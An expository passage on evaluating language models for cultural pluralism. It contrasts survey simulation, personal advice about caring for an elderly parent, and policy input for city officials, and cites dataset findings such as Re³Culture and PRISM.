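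The instruction also needs care, because a model may reproduce the views a community expects instead of those its members hold. Participants in Re³Culture reported both their own views and the views they thought their community expected. Simulated profiles were generally closer to the expected views, and to the views of adults under 45. This error is especially likely in a survey about caring for parents, since many people may privately want something other than what their neighbours expect of them. If no one has surveyed the population, the researcher has no score to maximise, and the simulated answers are a guess that needs checking.

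If a woman in Seoul asks the same question about her own mother, how Koreans in general would answer is of little use to her, and a reply drawn at random from their opinions would be worse than useless. The model should maximise the fit between its advice and her own priorities, as she describes them. Knowledge of her culture can help it guess what might matter to her, but Yao and colleagues argue that this knowledge should never override what she says. A short written description of her values may be enough to work from. Sorensen found that when a model wrote profiles of people's values from examples of their judgements, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those examples.

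Users' ratings are a poor measure of how well a model's advice fits their values. In PRISM dataset conversations about values or controversial subjects, only 11.4% of users' comments cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring a reply, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A test should ask users directly whether the advice reflects their priorities.

The limits here are factual accuracy and her freedom to decide. The reply should be right about costs, care services and her mother's medical needs, even if she would prefer to hear something else. It should also mention considerations she leaves out, such as her mother's wishes. If she rewords the question the next day, the advice should stay the same unless she has added something new. A single reply can still provide diversity by giving several options and the reasons for each.

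Finally, the city government has to choose between paying relatives who provide care and building more care homes. Officials need to see the positions that residents hold, including the uncommon ones, and the reasons behind them. The score to maximise is coverage, the proportion of residents who find their view fairly stated in the material. Asking for several different answers in one prompt suits this purpose well, as does using a group of agents, provided that nobody merges their answers into a vague compromise. The percentage of residents who hold each position should come from a real survey and appear next to the arguments.

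Coverage also has to include differences within cultures. In Re³Culture, the average difference on Schwartz's values between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. One agent per nationality would miss most of the variation within cultures. Coverage should be limited to authentic positions, however, since a model may have invented some of them. Reporting the majority view is also not enough. If most residents expect daughters to provide the care without pay, the officials should know that, but they should also hear from the daughters.
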